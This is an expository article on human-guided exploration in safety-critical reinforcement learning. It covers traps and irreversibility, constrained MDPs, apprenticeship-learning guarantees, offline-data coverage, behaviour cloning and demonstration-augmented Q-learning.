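# Human-guided exploration in safety-critical reinforcement learning

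## Why exploring is costly when mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting and observing the results. Human-guided exploration methods involve a person early in that process, when the program has learned the least. The person may perform the task first, control the machine during its first runs, or stand by to take over. These methods matter most for robots, vehicles and other physical systems, where one bad action during learning can wreck the machine or injure someone.

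### The learner and its dilemma

At each step, the program, called the *agent*, observes a *state*, chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate result. For a robot arm that has to push a cube to a mark on a table, the state includes the arm's joint angles and the cube's position, the action is a set of motor commands, and the reward might be 1 when the cube reaches the mark and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

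A *Markov decision process* describes the whole set-up mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

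where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later.

Many agents also learn a *critic*, a function that predicts future reward from a state and an action. A critic can also predict future danger. Many agents keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions that they continue to learn from. The buffer can include a human's transitions, because the agent can learn from transitions it didn't produce.

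The quality of a critic's predictions is limited by the experience behind them, which creates a dilemma between exploitation and exploration. *Exploitation* means taking the action that currently looks best. *Exploration* means taking actions with uncertain results to learn about them. An agent that only exploits may settle for the first passable method it finds, while one that only explores never uses what it has learned.

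*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that common methods for balancing exploration and exploitation, such as *epsilon-greedy* and *R-max*, make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action some small fraction of the time and the best-looking action otherwise. R-max treats every unfamiliar action as if it gave the maximum reward, so the agent seeks out whatever it has not tried. The paper adds that more sophisticated strategies, which commit to one exploratory plan over a long period, could do more harm than random actions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes the classical agent as one that accepts any short-term loss for long-term gain. That may be acceptable in a video game, where the worst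 result is a lost score, but not where a single unsafe action can break the system.

### How fast small risks add up

Suppose an agent acts for 1,000 steps per episode, an episode being one attempt at the task. It picks a random action 5% of the time, and one random action in 100 is fatal. Suppose also that its deliberate actions are perfectly safe, which flatters a beginner. The chance of a fatal action at any one step is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The chance of surviving one episode is

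$$(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 0.61,$$

and the chance of surviving ten in a row is

$$(1-0.0005)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.007,$$

or less than 1%. Ten episodes is also very little practice. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, trained a simulated robot arm for 10 million steps.

Cutting the share of random actions to 0.5% raises the agent's chance of surviving ten episodes back to 61%, because it explores less, trying about 50 random actions over those episodes instead of 500.

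In Shaik and Venkataraman's general form, if ε_t is the chance of entering an irreversible state at step t, the probability of still being safe after t steps is the product of the terms (1 − ε) up to that step. This product shrinks to zero if the risk per step stays above some fixed positive number. Reducing the randomness over time can keep the product above zero, but only if it fades fast enough for the risks to add up to a finite sum, and learning may require slower fading. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) contains an example with S states in a row and the large reward at the far end. If random exploration fades faster than t^(−1/(S−1)), the agent may visit the far end only a finite number of times. If exploration fades no faster than this, its rates add up without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain if any fixed share of the random actions is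 fatal.

A large negative reward for crashing teaches a robot to avoid crashes only after it has crashed. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) explains that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Some methods train a separate estimate of risk, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) notes that this can require repeated visits to the error states, which means repeated crashes.

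### Traps, and why most guarantees assume them away

A *catastrophe* is an outcome that must not happen even once, including at the start of training. A *trap* is a state from which no later action can restore good performance. For example, a cube on the floor is a trap for a robot arm fixed to a table, even though nothing has broken, because the arm cannot reach the cube to pick it up.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment *ergodic* if it has no traps, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other by following some policy. (Other authors call this property *communicating* and reserve "ergodic" for a stricter condition, under which every policy keeps reaching every state.) Standard proofs that an agent will learn a near-optimal policy depend on the absence of traps. They typically show that the agent tries every action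 often enough to estimate its value, which is possible only if it can always return to earlier states. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when interesting practical problems rarely satisfy it. Helicopter control, a standard dangerous task in this literature, does not satisfy it because a helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash.

Without the assumption that mistakes can be undone, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell beforehand which is which. It could permanently lose the high reward either by trying an action or by avoiding it.

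Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming resets or a communicating environment. Some work avoids it less visibly, through the definition of *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent earned and the reward a reference policy would have earned. This work compares the two only from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent in Hell counts as successful by that standard, since every action there is equally bad.

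Moldovan and Abbeel instead require exploration policies to be δ-safe, meaning that if the agent is recalled at a random moment, some return policy brings it back to its starting state with probability at least δ. The agent must be able to identify that return policy. If the way back is through one of two doors and the agent cannot tell which, exploring is not safe even though a way back exists. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general), so they enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm first computes the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that meets this condition.

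One test used a simulated Mars rover that could descend steep slopes but not climb them. The plain explorer promptly got stuck in a crater. The safe explorer reduced the uncertainty in its terrain map by more than twice as much at δ = 0.98, and by about eleven times as much at δ = 0.70. Caution increased exploration here because a stuck rover cannot explore further. Safe exploration took longer to plan, roughly 6 seconds a step against 1.6 at δ = 0.98. The test covered one patch of simulated terrain, and the rover started with height maps made from orbit, so part of the exploring had already been done from a safe distance.

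An explorer needs to check both that a state is safe and that it can return from it. In another simulated Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues found that an explorer that checked safety but not its way back soon ran out of safe paths, while one that checked only reachability classified every state as reachable, including the crater. Their method checked both and explored over 80% of the area that the rover could reach safely.

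Shaik and Venkataraman supply more direct evidence that agents fail because of irreversibility, not just because the tasks are hard. Their benchmark has a setting that enlarges a trap while leaving a path to the goal open. In a navigation task, agents trained without resets ended in the trap in none of the test runs at the lowest setting, 63% of them a quarter of the way up the range, and 93% at the highest setting. In a second task with the same geometry but a trap weak enough to escape, reset-free methods never ended up stuck. All of these experiments were run in simulation, where an exact reset is easy.

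In one of their experiments, a learned critic could predict with high accuracy that a cube was about to slide off the table. In the harder settings, the cube still fell about as often, even when the override was triggered by the simulator's perfect knowledge, because the arm could not reach around in front of the sliding cube. A human taking over the arm at the same moment would have had no better options.

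### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

An agent may crash many times during training before it learns a policy that never crashes. *Training-time safety* means avoiding catastrophes while the agent is still learning, and much of the research called "safe reinforcement learning" does not address it. García and Fernández define the field as covering safety during learning "and/or" deployment, and remark that most methods that alter the agent's objective aim for a safe policy at the end of training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls for safety during both learning and deployment.

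The usual formal tool is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost c_t to each step, and a limit d:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]\le d.$$

In experiments, the cost is often 1 when the agent enters a state that the designers have marked as forbidden, and 0 otherwise. Entering such a state is called a *constraint violation*, and it is the usual experimental stand-in for a catastrophe. The formula limits only the average cost, so when d is above zero, a policy that occasionally crashes can still satisfy it. It also applies only to the policy that training should produce, and doesn't restrict what the agent does during training. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) treats violations early in training as inevitable for an agent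 without prior knowledge, and its unsafe zones are undesirable rather than deadly.

Newer methods have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations become rarer late in training. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports fewer or comparable violations "except during the first epochs", which matter most for a physical robot. Faster learning can also mean more violations. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated benchmark tasks, the P3O algorithm learned faster than two other algorithms on five of eight tasks but had the highest cumulative violation on seven.

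Standard metrics tend to hide mistakes made during training. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), benchmark metrics either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it. Better measures exist, such as the number of training runs that reached the goal without a single violation, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports.

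### Where a human can come in

García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some external knowledge, meaning knowledge that does not come from its own trial and error. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book. The person needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. Engineers often write such knowledge in by hand, for instance as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few possible disasters and the designers know all of them. A person who can do the task has much of the same knowledge without having to write it down.

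There are five main ways to use that person. The table classifies them using the field's two most useful taxonomies, though some fit only loosely.

| What the human does | Place in the survey by García and Fernández | Nearest proposal in Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acts first and leaves data for the learner | Initial knowledge; policies from demonstrations | Use demonstrations |
| Marks out a region where the agent may explore | No heading of its own; closest to constrained criteria | Bounded exploration |
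| Supplies data for a simulator | Policies from demonstrations, by way of a learned model | Simulated exploration |
| Answers when the agent asks | Teacher advice: the learner asks | Human oversight |
| Watches and takes over | Teacher advice: the teacher decides | Human oversight |

The survey first divides methods into those that change what the agent optimises (such as its worst case or its return under a constraint) and those that change how it explores. Human help falls mostly in the second category, within the subcategory of external knowledge.

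A *demonstration* is a recorded run in which a human, or a stand-in controller, performs the task. The simplest way to use one is *behaviour cloning*, in which the designer fits a policy to reproduce the human's action from each recorded state, much as an image classifier learns labels from photographs. Fitting the policy involves no exploration, but when the policy runs, it pushes the cube a little off the human's line and reaches a state the human never visited, where it has no recorded action to copy. This is *distribution shift*, in which the agent meets states unlike those in its training data. Amodei and colleagues stress that a learned system in unfamiliar states may also overestimate how well it is performing. How soon the policy reaches such states depends on the data's *coverage*, which is how much of the relevant range of states and actions it contains.

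Amodei and colleagues suggested two ways to use demonstrations, both as research directions without experiments. Expert runs of near-optimal behaviour might let designers avoid exploration altogether. More modestly, demonstrations could provide a baseline policy, with the agent exploring only within a limited distance of it. García and Fernández had already given a reason to doubt the first approach. Demonstrations of limited quality limit what the agent can learn, and an agent that goes beyond them must again work out what to do in states that nobody demonstrated. They think a good starting point is not enough and want a teacher available during later exploration as well.

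A live teacher may be unable to check every exploratory action if the agent takes too many or takes them too quickly. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Gu and colleagues call the amount of human labour that complex real-world tasks require "prohibitive".

### Reading the experiments

Four measures make these very different methods comparable, though any one of them is easy to satisfy alone. The first is the number of catastrophes during training. A robot arm that never moves scores perfectly on this measure. A clean record can also be weak evidence of safety, since 100 independent episodes without a crash are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of nearly 3% per episode. The count also depends on whether it includes the human's own accidents while demonstrating.

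The second measure is final performance, which shows when a robot arm has avoided mistakes only by never moving. The third is human hours. Many experiments instead report an *intervention rate*, the share of steps or episodes in which a human takes over, but this leaves out the time a supervisor spends watching, which could be eight hours for two interventions. Experiments that use a scripted controller in place of the human provide little evidence about how much human time a method requires.

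The fourth criterion is how far the agent goes beyond what the human showed it. This is needed because a faithful copy of a competent driver would do well on the other three, with few crashes, good performance and modest labour costs, yet would have learned nothing the driver did not already know. To do better than the driver, an agent must at some point take an action whose result nobody has shown it.

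## When a demonstration can replace exploration: the theory

An agent that starts with enough demonstrations can match its teacher without exploring on purpose. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for two classes of problem while working on autonomous helicopters. At every attempt, their agent runs the policy that looks best on the data so far. The proof is the main theoretical argument for letting a human do the early exploring. However, the proof measures success only by reward, so it does not distinguish a harmless failure from a crash.

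### Exploring on purpose

Abbeel and Ng were responding to an algorithm called E3, short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that E3 learns near-optimal behaviour after a number of actions that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the number of actions needed by some fixed factor, whereas under exponential growth adding just one state would do so.

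In E3, a state is "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate its results reliably. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it makes two plans using a partial model in which a single dead-end state represents all unknown states. One plan maximizes reward within the known states, and the other maximizes the chance of reaching an unknown state within T steps.

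Kearns and Singh's "Explore or Exploit Lemma" guarantees that either some policy achieves a return within α of the best possible without leaving the known states, or some policy leaves them with probability greater than α/G, where G is the largest return possible in T steps. This is because if the best policy achieves a much higher return than any policy that stays in the known states, the difference must come from other states, so the best policy must reach them fairly often.

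Whenever the known states are not good enough, E3 sends the agent towards the states it has explored least. Abbeel and Ng note that these include states that lead to a crash for a helicopter, and may include an explosion in a chemical plant. They conclude that E3 is not practical for many robotics applications. E3's guarantee is also weaker where mistakes are permanent. In such environments, Kearns and Singh promise near-optimal behaviour only from the state where the agent ends up, the lenient standard that Plaut and colleagues criticise.

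### Letting the teacher go first

Abbeel and Ng replace deliberate exploration with the following loop:

1. A teacher performs the task a number of times. The designer records every state and action, and averages the teacher's returns.
2. The agent fits a model of the dynamics to all the recordings so far.
3. It computes a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that model.
4. It runs this policy on the real system for a fixed number of trials and records them.
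5. If the average return is within α/2 of the teacher's, the loop stops. Otherwise, the agent adds the new recordings to the old ones and goes back to step 2.

The agent knows the states, actions, reward function and trial length in advance, and has to learn only the transition function. In a problem with finitely many states, its model of the transitions is a table of observed frequencies. In a continuous problem, such as helicopter flight, Abbeel and Ng assume that the next state is a linear function of the control inputs and some features of the current state, plus random noise, and they estimate the coefficients by regression.

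Here the agent uses the teacher's recordings to learn a model of how the machine responds to its controls, rather than to copy the teacher's actions as in behaviour cloning. It then uses the model to choose its own actions, so it can act sensibly in a state the teacher never visited, as long as the model is accurate in that state.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loop stops after a polynomial number of iterations with a policy π that satisfies

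$$U_M(\pi)\ \ge\ U_M(\pi_T)-\alpha .$$

Here U_M is the expected total reward on the real system M, π_T is the teacher's policy, and α is the shortfall the designer will accept. The number of iterations is polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, the trial length, the maximum reward and the size of the problem. The required numbers of demonstrations and test trials are also polynomial.

### Why the loop must stop

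The proof rests on the *Simulation Lemma*, which limits how wrong a model can be about a policy:

$$|U_M(\pi)-U_{\hat M}(\pi)|\ \le\ H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}+\eta H R_{\max}.$$

M is the real system and M̂ is the model. H is the number of steps in a trial, and R_max is the largest reward for a single step. The lemma concerns a set of state-action pairs that the model describes well. Within this set, ε is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured as the total probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. η is the probability that a trial under policy π goes outside the set.

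The first term covers the small errors inside the set. At each of the H steps, the model and reality diverge with probability at most ε, so the probability that they diverge at some point in the trial is at most Hε. If they do, the predicted return can be wrong by at most HR_max. The second term covers trials that leave the set, where the prediction can also be wrong by up to HR_max.

With 20 steps, a maximum reward of 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, compared with a maximum possible return of about 20. The first term grows with the square of the trial length. At 1,000 steps with the same ε, that term is 1,000, as large as the maximum possible return, so the bound is no longer informative.

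If the loop doesn't stop after an iteration, the agent's policy earned clearly less than the teacher's on the real system. Yet the model predicted that it would do at least as well, because the planner chose it when the teacher's policy was also available. The model is accurate about the teacher's policy because the demonstrations cover the states that policy usually visits, and Abbeel and Ng prove that later data cannot spoil this accuracy. The model must therefore have overestimated the agent's policy.

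According to the Simulation Lemma, the model can be this wrong about a policy only if the policy visits badly modelled state-action pairs. In the finite case, the chance of such a visit is at least α/(16HR_max) per trial. Each visit adds data about the pair, and the model becomes accurate for that pair after a polynomial number of visits. There are only finitely many pairs, so these failures eventually stop.

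A polynomial number of demonstrations can still be enormous. For a problem with 21 states, two actions, 20 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an accepted shortfall of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives more than 10^17 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and a single demonstration may be enough if actions always have the same result. Kearns and Singh also concede that their own bounds are far too large to be practical. Both theorems help show what determines how much data is needed, but an engineer cannot use them to decide how many hours of piloting to record.

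The teacher does not need to be good at the task. According to Abbeel and Ng, the proof requires only that the first model be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, and so are bad demonstrations that pass through the good parts of the state space. The loop as written still stops as soon as the agent matches the teacher's average, so a designer with a poor teacher would have to set a higher target. For the same reason, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will outperform a good teacher.

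### A crash counts as one bad trial

The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative, and that each trial ends after H steps and the next begins from a fresh start. A trial in which the helicopter crashes immediately therefore earns no less reward than one in which it sits on the ground and earns nothing. In both cases, the next trial begins with the helicopter in working order.

Limiting the number of iterations therefore does not keep the number of crashes acceptably low. Each failed iteration involves many trials of a policy that turns out to be worse than the teacher's. For the small problem above, the proof requires more than five million test trials per iteration, and it does not rule out a crash in any of them.

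The proof also depends on the agent entering badly modelled states, since that is how the model improves. Strictly speaking, these visits are not exploration, because the agent chooses its actions for their predicted return and not to improve the model, but a crash does the same damage either way. The planner may even steer the agent towards such states, because a search for the highest predicted return favours states whose return the model overestimates.

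Abbeel and Ng claim that exploitation policies tend to be "more benign" in practice, but this comes from their experience and is not part of the theorem. They report that none of the dozens of exploitation policies they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth, as a human pilot had done before their first crash. This is encouraging, but it does not mean that none of those policies crashed.

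### A chain of 20 steps

A small example shows how much a demonstration can help. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes a "key-lock" problem in which the states form a chain. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the other leads back to the beginning. The only reward is at the far end. Suppose the chain has 20 steps, each attempt lasts 20 actions, and an action always has the same result. An agent that acts at random must guess right 20 times in a row to reach the reward, which happens on average once in 2^20 = 1,048,576 attempts.

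One demonstration solves the problem immediately. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short commentary on Abbeel and Ng's result, notes that, in general, a novice might memorise from a single showing a sequence that would take exponentially long to find by accident. The demonstration also makes the other actions easy to test. The agent follows the demonstrated path to some step, takes the other action once, and records the result. After 20 such deviations, it has a result for every action in the chain.

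However, the comparison with random search exaggerates the benefit of a demonstration, because a systematic explorer without a teacher also does well. It records which action failed in each state and takes the other one next time. It reaches the end after about 10 wrong actions on average, and at most 20. According to Langford, E3 and Delayed Q-learning both need only a polynomial number of exploratory steps in any finite Markov decision process.

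If each wrong action is instead a trap, which is not the case in Langford's version, then every one of them costs a robot.

| Learner | Wrong actions if they lead back to the start | Robots lost if wrong actions are traps | Chance that the first robot survives among traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search until the first success | At least one in each of about a million attempts | About a million | About 1 in a million |
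| Systematic explorer, no demonstration, until the first success | About 10 | About 10 | About 1 in a million |
| Copies one demonstration | 0 | 0 | Certain |
| Has one demonstration and tests every alternative | 20 | 20 | None |

With only one robot, systematic exploration is no better than guessing, because the agent gets no second attempt in which to use what it has learned. The demonstration is therefore most useful when mistakes are permanent, but only if the agent's goal is just to match the teacher. Finding out whether any of the other 20 actions leads somewhere better would cause 20 catastrophes. If actions had random results, the agent would have to repeat each test, causing even more.

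### A teacher who waits for failure

In Abbeel and Ng's approach, the teacher gives every demonstration before the agent's first attempt, and so has to guess what the agent will need. In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010), the agent attempts the task first. If the teacher could have done better, they then demonstrate the whole task from the same starting point.

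The proof divides attempts into three cases. In the first, the agent encounters something its model predicts incorrectly and learns from it. In the second, the agent does about as well as the teacher. In the third, the agent does worse even though its model correctly predicted the agent's return, so the model must underestimate the return of the teacher's policy. The teacher's demonstration is then likely to contain something the model predicts incorrectly. If the model can make only a polynomial number of mistakes before it is accurate, the teacher has to give only a polynomial number of useful demonstrations.

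This kind of teaching can exponentially reduce the exploration needed, even compared with a systematic explorer. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with n tumblers that opens only when all the relevant ones are set correctly. Unlike the chain, the lock doesn't show partial progress, so an agent on its own may have to try exponentially many combinations. E3 would not help, because the number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states, and the lock has exponentially many states.

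A learner with a teacher can start by assuming that every feature of the first successful setting is necessary. Each later success that lacks one of those features shows that the feature is unnecessary, so the learner needs at most n useful demonstrations, where n is the number of features.

Walsh and colleagues also tested the method on a small Lego robot that had to carry out a taxi-like task. A human drove it for the demonstrations. When the robot started with a model of how the walls behaved, it needed 5 demonstrations and 159 learning steps before it completed the task twice on its own. When it had to learn this too, it needed 10 demonstrations and 516 steps. Both results are far below the theory's worst case, but the environment was simple and the designers had specified which conditions the robot might encounter.

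The weakness of this arrangement for dangerous tasks is that the teacher demonstrates only after the agent has done something worse than the teacher would have done. A later version, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011), makes this problem worse. The agent forecasts its own return before each attempt, and the teacher demonstrates only if the forecast is clearly lower than what the teacher would earn.

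This greatly reduces the teaching needed. In a simulated block-stacking task, the agent usually needed one demonstration to learn when each action was possible, and then learned by itself how reliable the actions were. In a second simulation, the teacher hunted a monster as well as possible but ignored some berries that were also worth points. The agent learned to hunt from the teacher and to collect the berries by exploring, so it did better than the teacher.

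Under the same rule, an overconfident agent gets no help. Walsh and colleagues intend this, because such an agent will learn from its mistakes and they consider a teacher's time far more valuable than an agent's steps. That judgement is reasonable for stacking simulated blocks, but not for a robot that could destroy itself in one step. Such a robot most needs someone to intervene when it wrongly expects to do well.

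### Which recordings are good enough

Abbeel and Ng's method needs a model of the dynamics, which is hard to learn when the state is, for example, a camera image. In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) keep the greedy loop but drop the model. They start from *offline data*, a fixed set of transitions that a person or another controller recorded earlier. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, fits a critic to the offline data, takes the actions to which the critic assigns the highest value, and refits the critic on both the offline data and the resulting *online data*. In the version they analyse, the agent never explores on purpose.

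Their guarantee has four conditions:

- The offline data must cover some high-quality policy.
- The environment must have low *bilinear rank*, which roughly limits how many independent ways the critic can be wrong.
- The critic must be flexible enough to represent the result of each update exactly, a property called *Bellman completeness*.
- The designer must be able to solve ordinary least-squares regression problems.

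The first condition is the one that a human demonstrator can affect. A common measure of it is the *concentrability coefficient*. In its simplest form, this is

$$C^*=\max_{s,a,h}\frac{d^*_h(s,a)}{d^{\,\text{data}}_h(s,a)},$$

where d*_h(s,a) is the probability that the good policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and the denominator is the same probability in the recorded data. A value of 1 means that the data match the good policy exactly. In the 20-step chain, data from random runs alone give a coefficient of about a million at the last step. Replacing half of those runs with correct ones brings it down to about 2. The data therefore do not have to be consistently good, as long as the good behaviour appears often enough.

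Song and colleagues found the same pattern in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where random play almost never earns a reward. With 100,000 recorded transitions, Hy-Q learned nearly ten times faster than an online method designed for this game. Behaviour cloning failed completely when half of the data came from a random policy, because it copied the random actions too.

In small problems, however, demonstrations save only a modest amount of data. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) describes an earlier result in which the amount of data an agent needs grows with the smaller of C* and the number of actions. Since C* is at least 1, perfect demonstrations in a problem with two actions save at most half of the data. This fits the chain, where the demonstration supplies 20 of the 40 results the agent would otherwise have to discover. The theory gives every sample the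 same weight, but in the chain with traps, the 20 samples missing from the demonstration are the fatal ones.

When the recordings miss part of what a good policy needs, the agent has to find out the rest. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if C* is infinite, meaning the good policy visits something absent from the data, no algorithm can improve on the recorded behaviour there without further assumptions or new data. One response is *pessimism*, where the agent assigns a low value to poorly documented actions. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) notes that this is now the usual way to obtain guarantees from data with partial coverage. In the chain, a pessimistic agent would copy the demonstration and never test anything else.

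The other response is to explore online. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) uses a measure that divides the problem into a part covered by the recordings and a part that the agent must cover online. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Song and colleagues' guarantee can become arbitrarily bad as the data get worse, and offers one that falls back to the ordinary online guarantee instead. This is a statistical improvement, but a physical robot in the fallback case would have to explore as if it had no demonstrations.

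Even good recordings can mislead an agent if the machine or its surroundings have since changed, for example if a pilot made them in a lighter helicopter. In *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026), the value of the recordings depends on both their coverage and the size of this change.

All of these conditions concern whether the demonstrations cover good behaviour, not whether they cover danger. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane shows how to stay there but provides no data on what happens at the edge of the road. If the critic's value estimate for the edge is too high, a greedy agent will drive there and learn the consequences by experience.

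## Starting a learner from human experience

An agent that starts from human data must eventually choose its own actions. In the simplest arrangement, a person controls the robot while the learner observes, and then the learner takes over. Later methods differ mainly in what the learner keeps from the human data and how abruptly it takes control.

### Watching before driving

*Practical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2000) presented an algorithm that learned quickly from a small amount of human data, and tested it on one simulated task and one real robot. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2002) then divided training into two phases. In the first, either a person with a joystick or a simple control program drives the robot, while the learner records every state, action and reward and updates its critic. In the second,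 the learner chooses the actions and keeps learning from them.

The critic's estimate, written Q(s,a), assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after taking action a in state s. After every step, the learner applies the rule

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left(r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\right),$$

where α, set to 0.2 in these experiments, controls how far one new result shifts the old estimate. The rule works no matter who chose the action, and it does not try to reproduce the person's route.

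The algorithm also had a safeguard against overestimating unfamiliar actions. When the learner needed the value of a state and action outside its data, the program returned a weighted average of nearby recorded values, which can never be higher than the highest of them.

The robot was a wheeled indoor machine with a laser range-finder, and the learner controlled only the robot's turning. In the first task, the robot had to reach the end of a corridor, where it received the only reward. After 30 runs driven by a simple steering program, the learner's policy was significantly faster than the best of those runs. After 35 more runs under its own control, the learner did as well as one of the researchers could with a joystick, within statistical error.

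Smart and Kaelbling then repeated the experiment in a longer corridor with a person driving the first runs. The person drove "quite sloppily", yet the learner improved faster than it had with the steering program. They attribute this to the greater variety of the person's runs, which gave the learner better coverage.

The second task was to reach a target about three metres away without hitting an obstacle. The learner needed 15 joystick runs before it could reach the target, but it eventually matched the researchers here too. Each task took about two hours of training. For comparison, the researchers simulated a robot that turned at random. It started three metres from the target, facing straight at it, with no obstacle in the way. It reached the target within a simulated week in only 18.7% of runs. Those successful runs took about six and a half hours on average, longer than the real robot's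 battery lasted.

The experiments therefore show a large saving in time, but they provide much less evidence about safety, because Smart and Kaelbling do not report how many times the robot hit something during training. They also tested the learner's policy after every five training runs, including those in the first phase, to check whether it was ready to take control. In these tests, the learner drove the robot before it could reach the target.

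Performance dropped briefly just after the handover in both tasks, and Smart and Kaelbling had seen the same drop in many other settings. Their explanation is that the first phase produces fairly predictable experiences, while the learner's own driving produces many new ones that it needs time to absorb. The drop meant a slower trip in a corridor, but a helicopter could crash during the same adjustment.

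### How copying errors grow

Behaviour cloning followed by reinforcement learning gives the learner a policy to begin with, as well as data. The procedure has three steps:

1. The designer fits a policy to the human's recorded states and actions.
2. The cloned policy runs on the machine, and a critic learns from the results.
3. The agent changes the policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

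The second step can cause a crash before the agent has tried to improve anything. If the clone chooses a badly wrong action once in 10,000 time steps on average, the chance of at least one such action in an episode of 6,000 time steps is about 45%. The real risk may be higher, because distribution shift makes further errors more likely after the first.

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in an informal test with a simulated helicopter. They stored every state and action from 100 flights by a competent automatic controller, 600,000 pairs in all. A clone of the controller, which repeated the action from the stored state closest to its current one, crashed continuously. No stored state matched the current one exactly, so each action was slightly wrong, and the errors added up until the helicopter was far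 from any recorded state.

The same kind of copying worked well in simulated car parking and in a business-management game, but failed in most attempts at balancing a pole on a moving cart. More data of the same kind would not easily solve the problem for the helicopter, because the teacher's flights rarely show how to recover from the clone's mistakes.

The solution was to let the clone fly during data collection. The memory starts empty. When the clone reaches a state close to a stored one, it repeats the stored action. Otherwise the teacher acts, and the clone stores the state with the teacher's action. The memory therefore fills with states that the clone reaches. With a memory limited to 49,735 pairs, the resulting policy hovered without crashing, but its average return was about 9% worse than the teacher's. The teacher also has to remain ready to act throughout, so recording a few flights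 in advance is no longer enough.

The third step has a different weakness, which is that the critic may overestimate an action the human never took, as with the edge of the road in the previous section. Suppose it correctly values braking at 8 in some state but values accelerating at 9. The agent will then learn to accelerate in that state, making a sound policy dangerous.

### Keeping demonstrations in the replay buffer

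*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester and colleagues, 2018), or DQfD, addresses this weakness directly. It puts the demonstrations in the replay buffer and trains the critic on them before the agent acts. In addition to the usual prediction error, it minimises

$$\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\right]-Q(s,a_E).$$

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and ℓ is zero for that action and a fixed positive margin for every other action. With a margin of 1, the critic in the example has a loss of (9 + 1) − 8 = 2. Training reduces this loss until the value of accelerating is at least 1 below that of braking.

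The agent then begins acting and adds its own transitions to the buffer, but it never deletes the demonstrations. It more often samples transitions whose value the critic predicted badly. The margin prevents overestimates only in states that the demonstrator visited. Hester and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games, where a failure does no physical damage.

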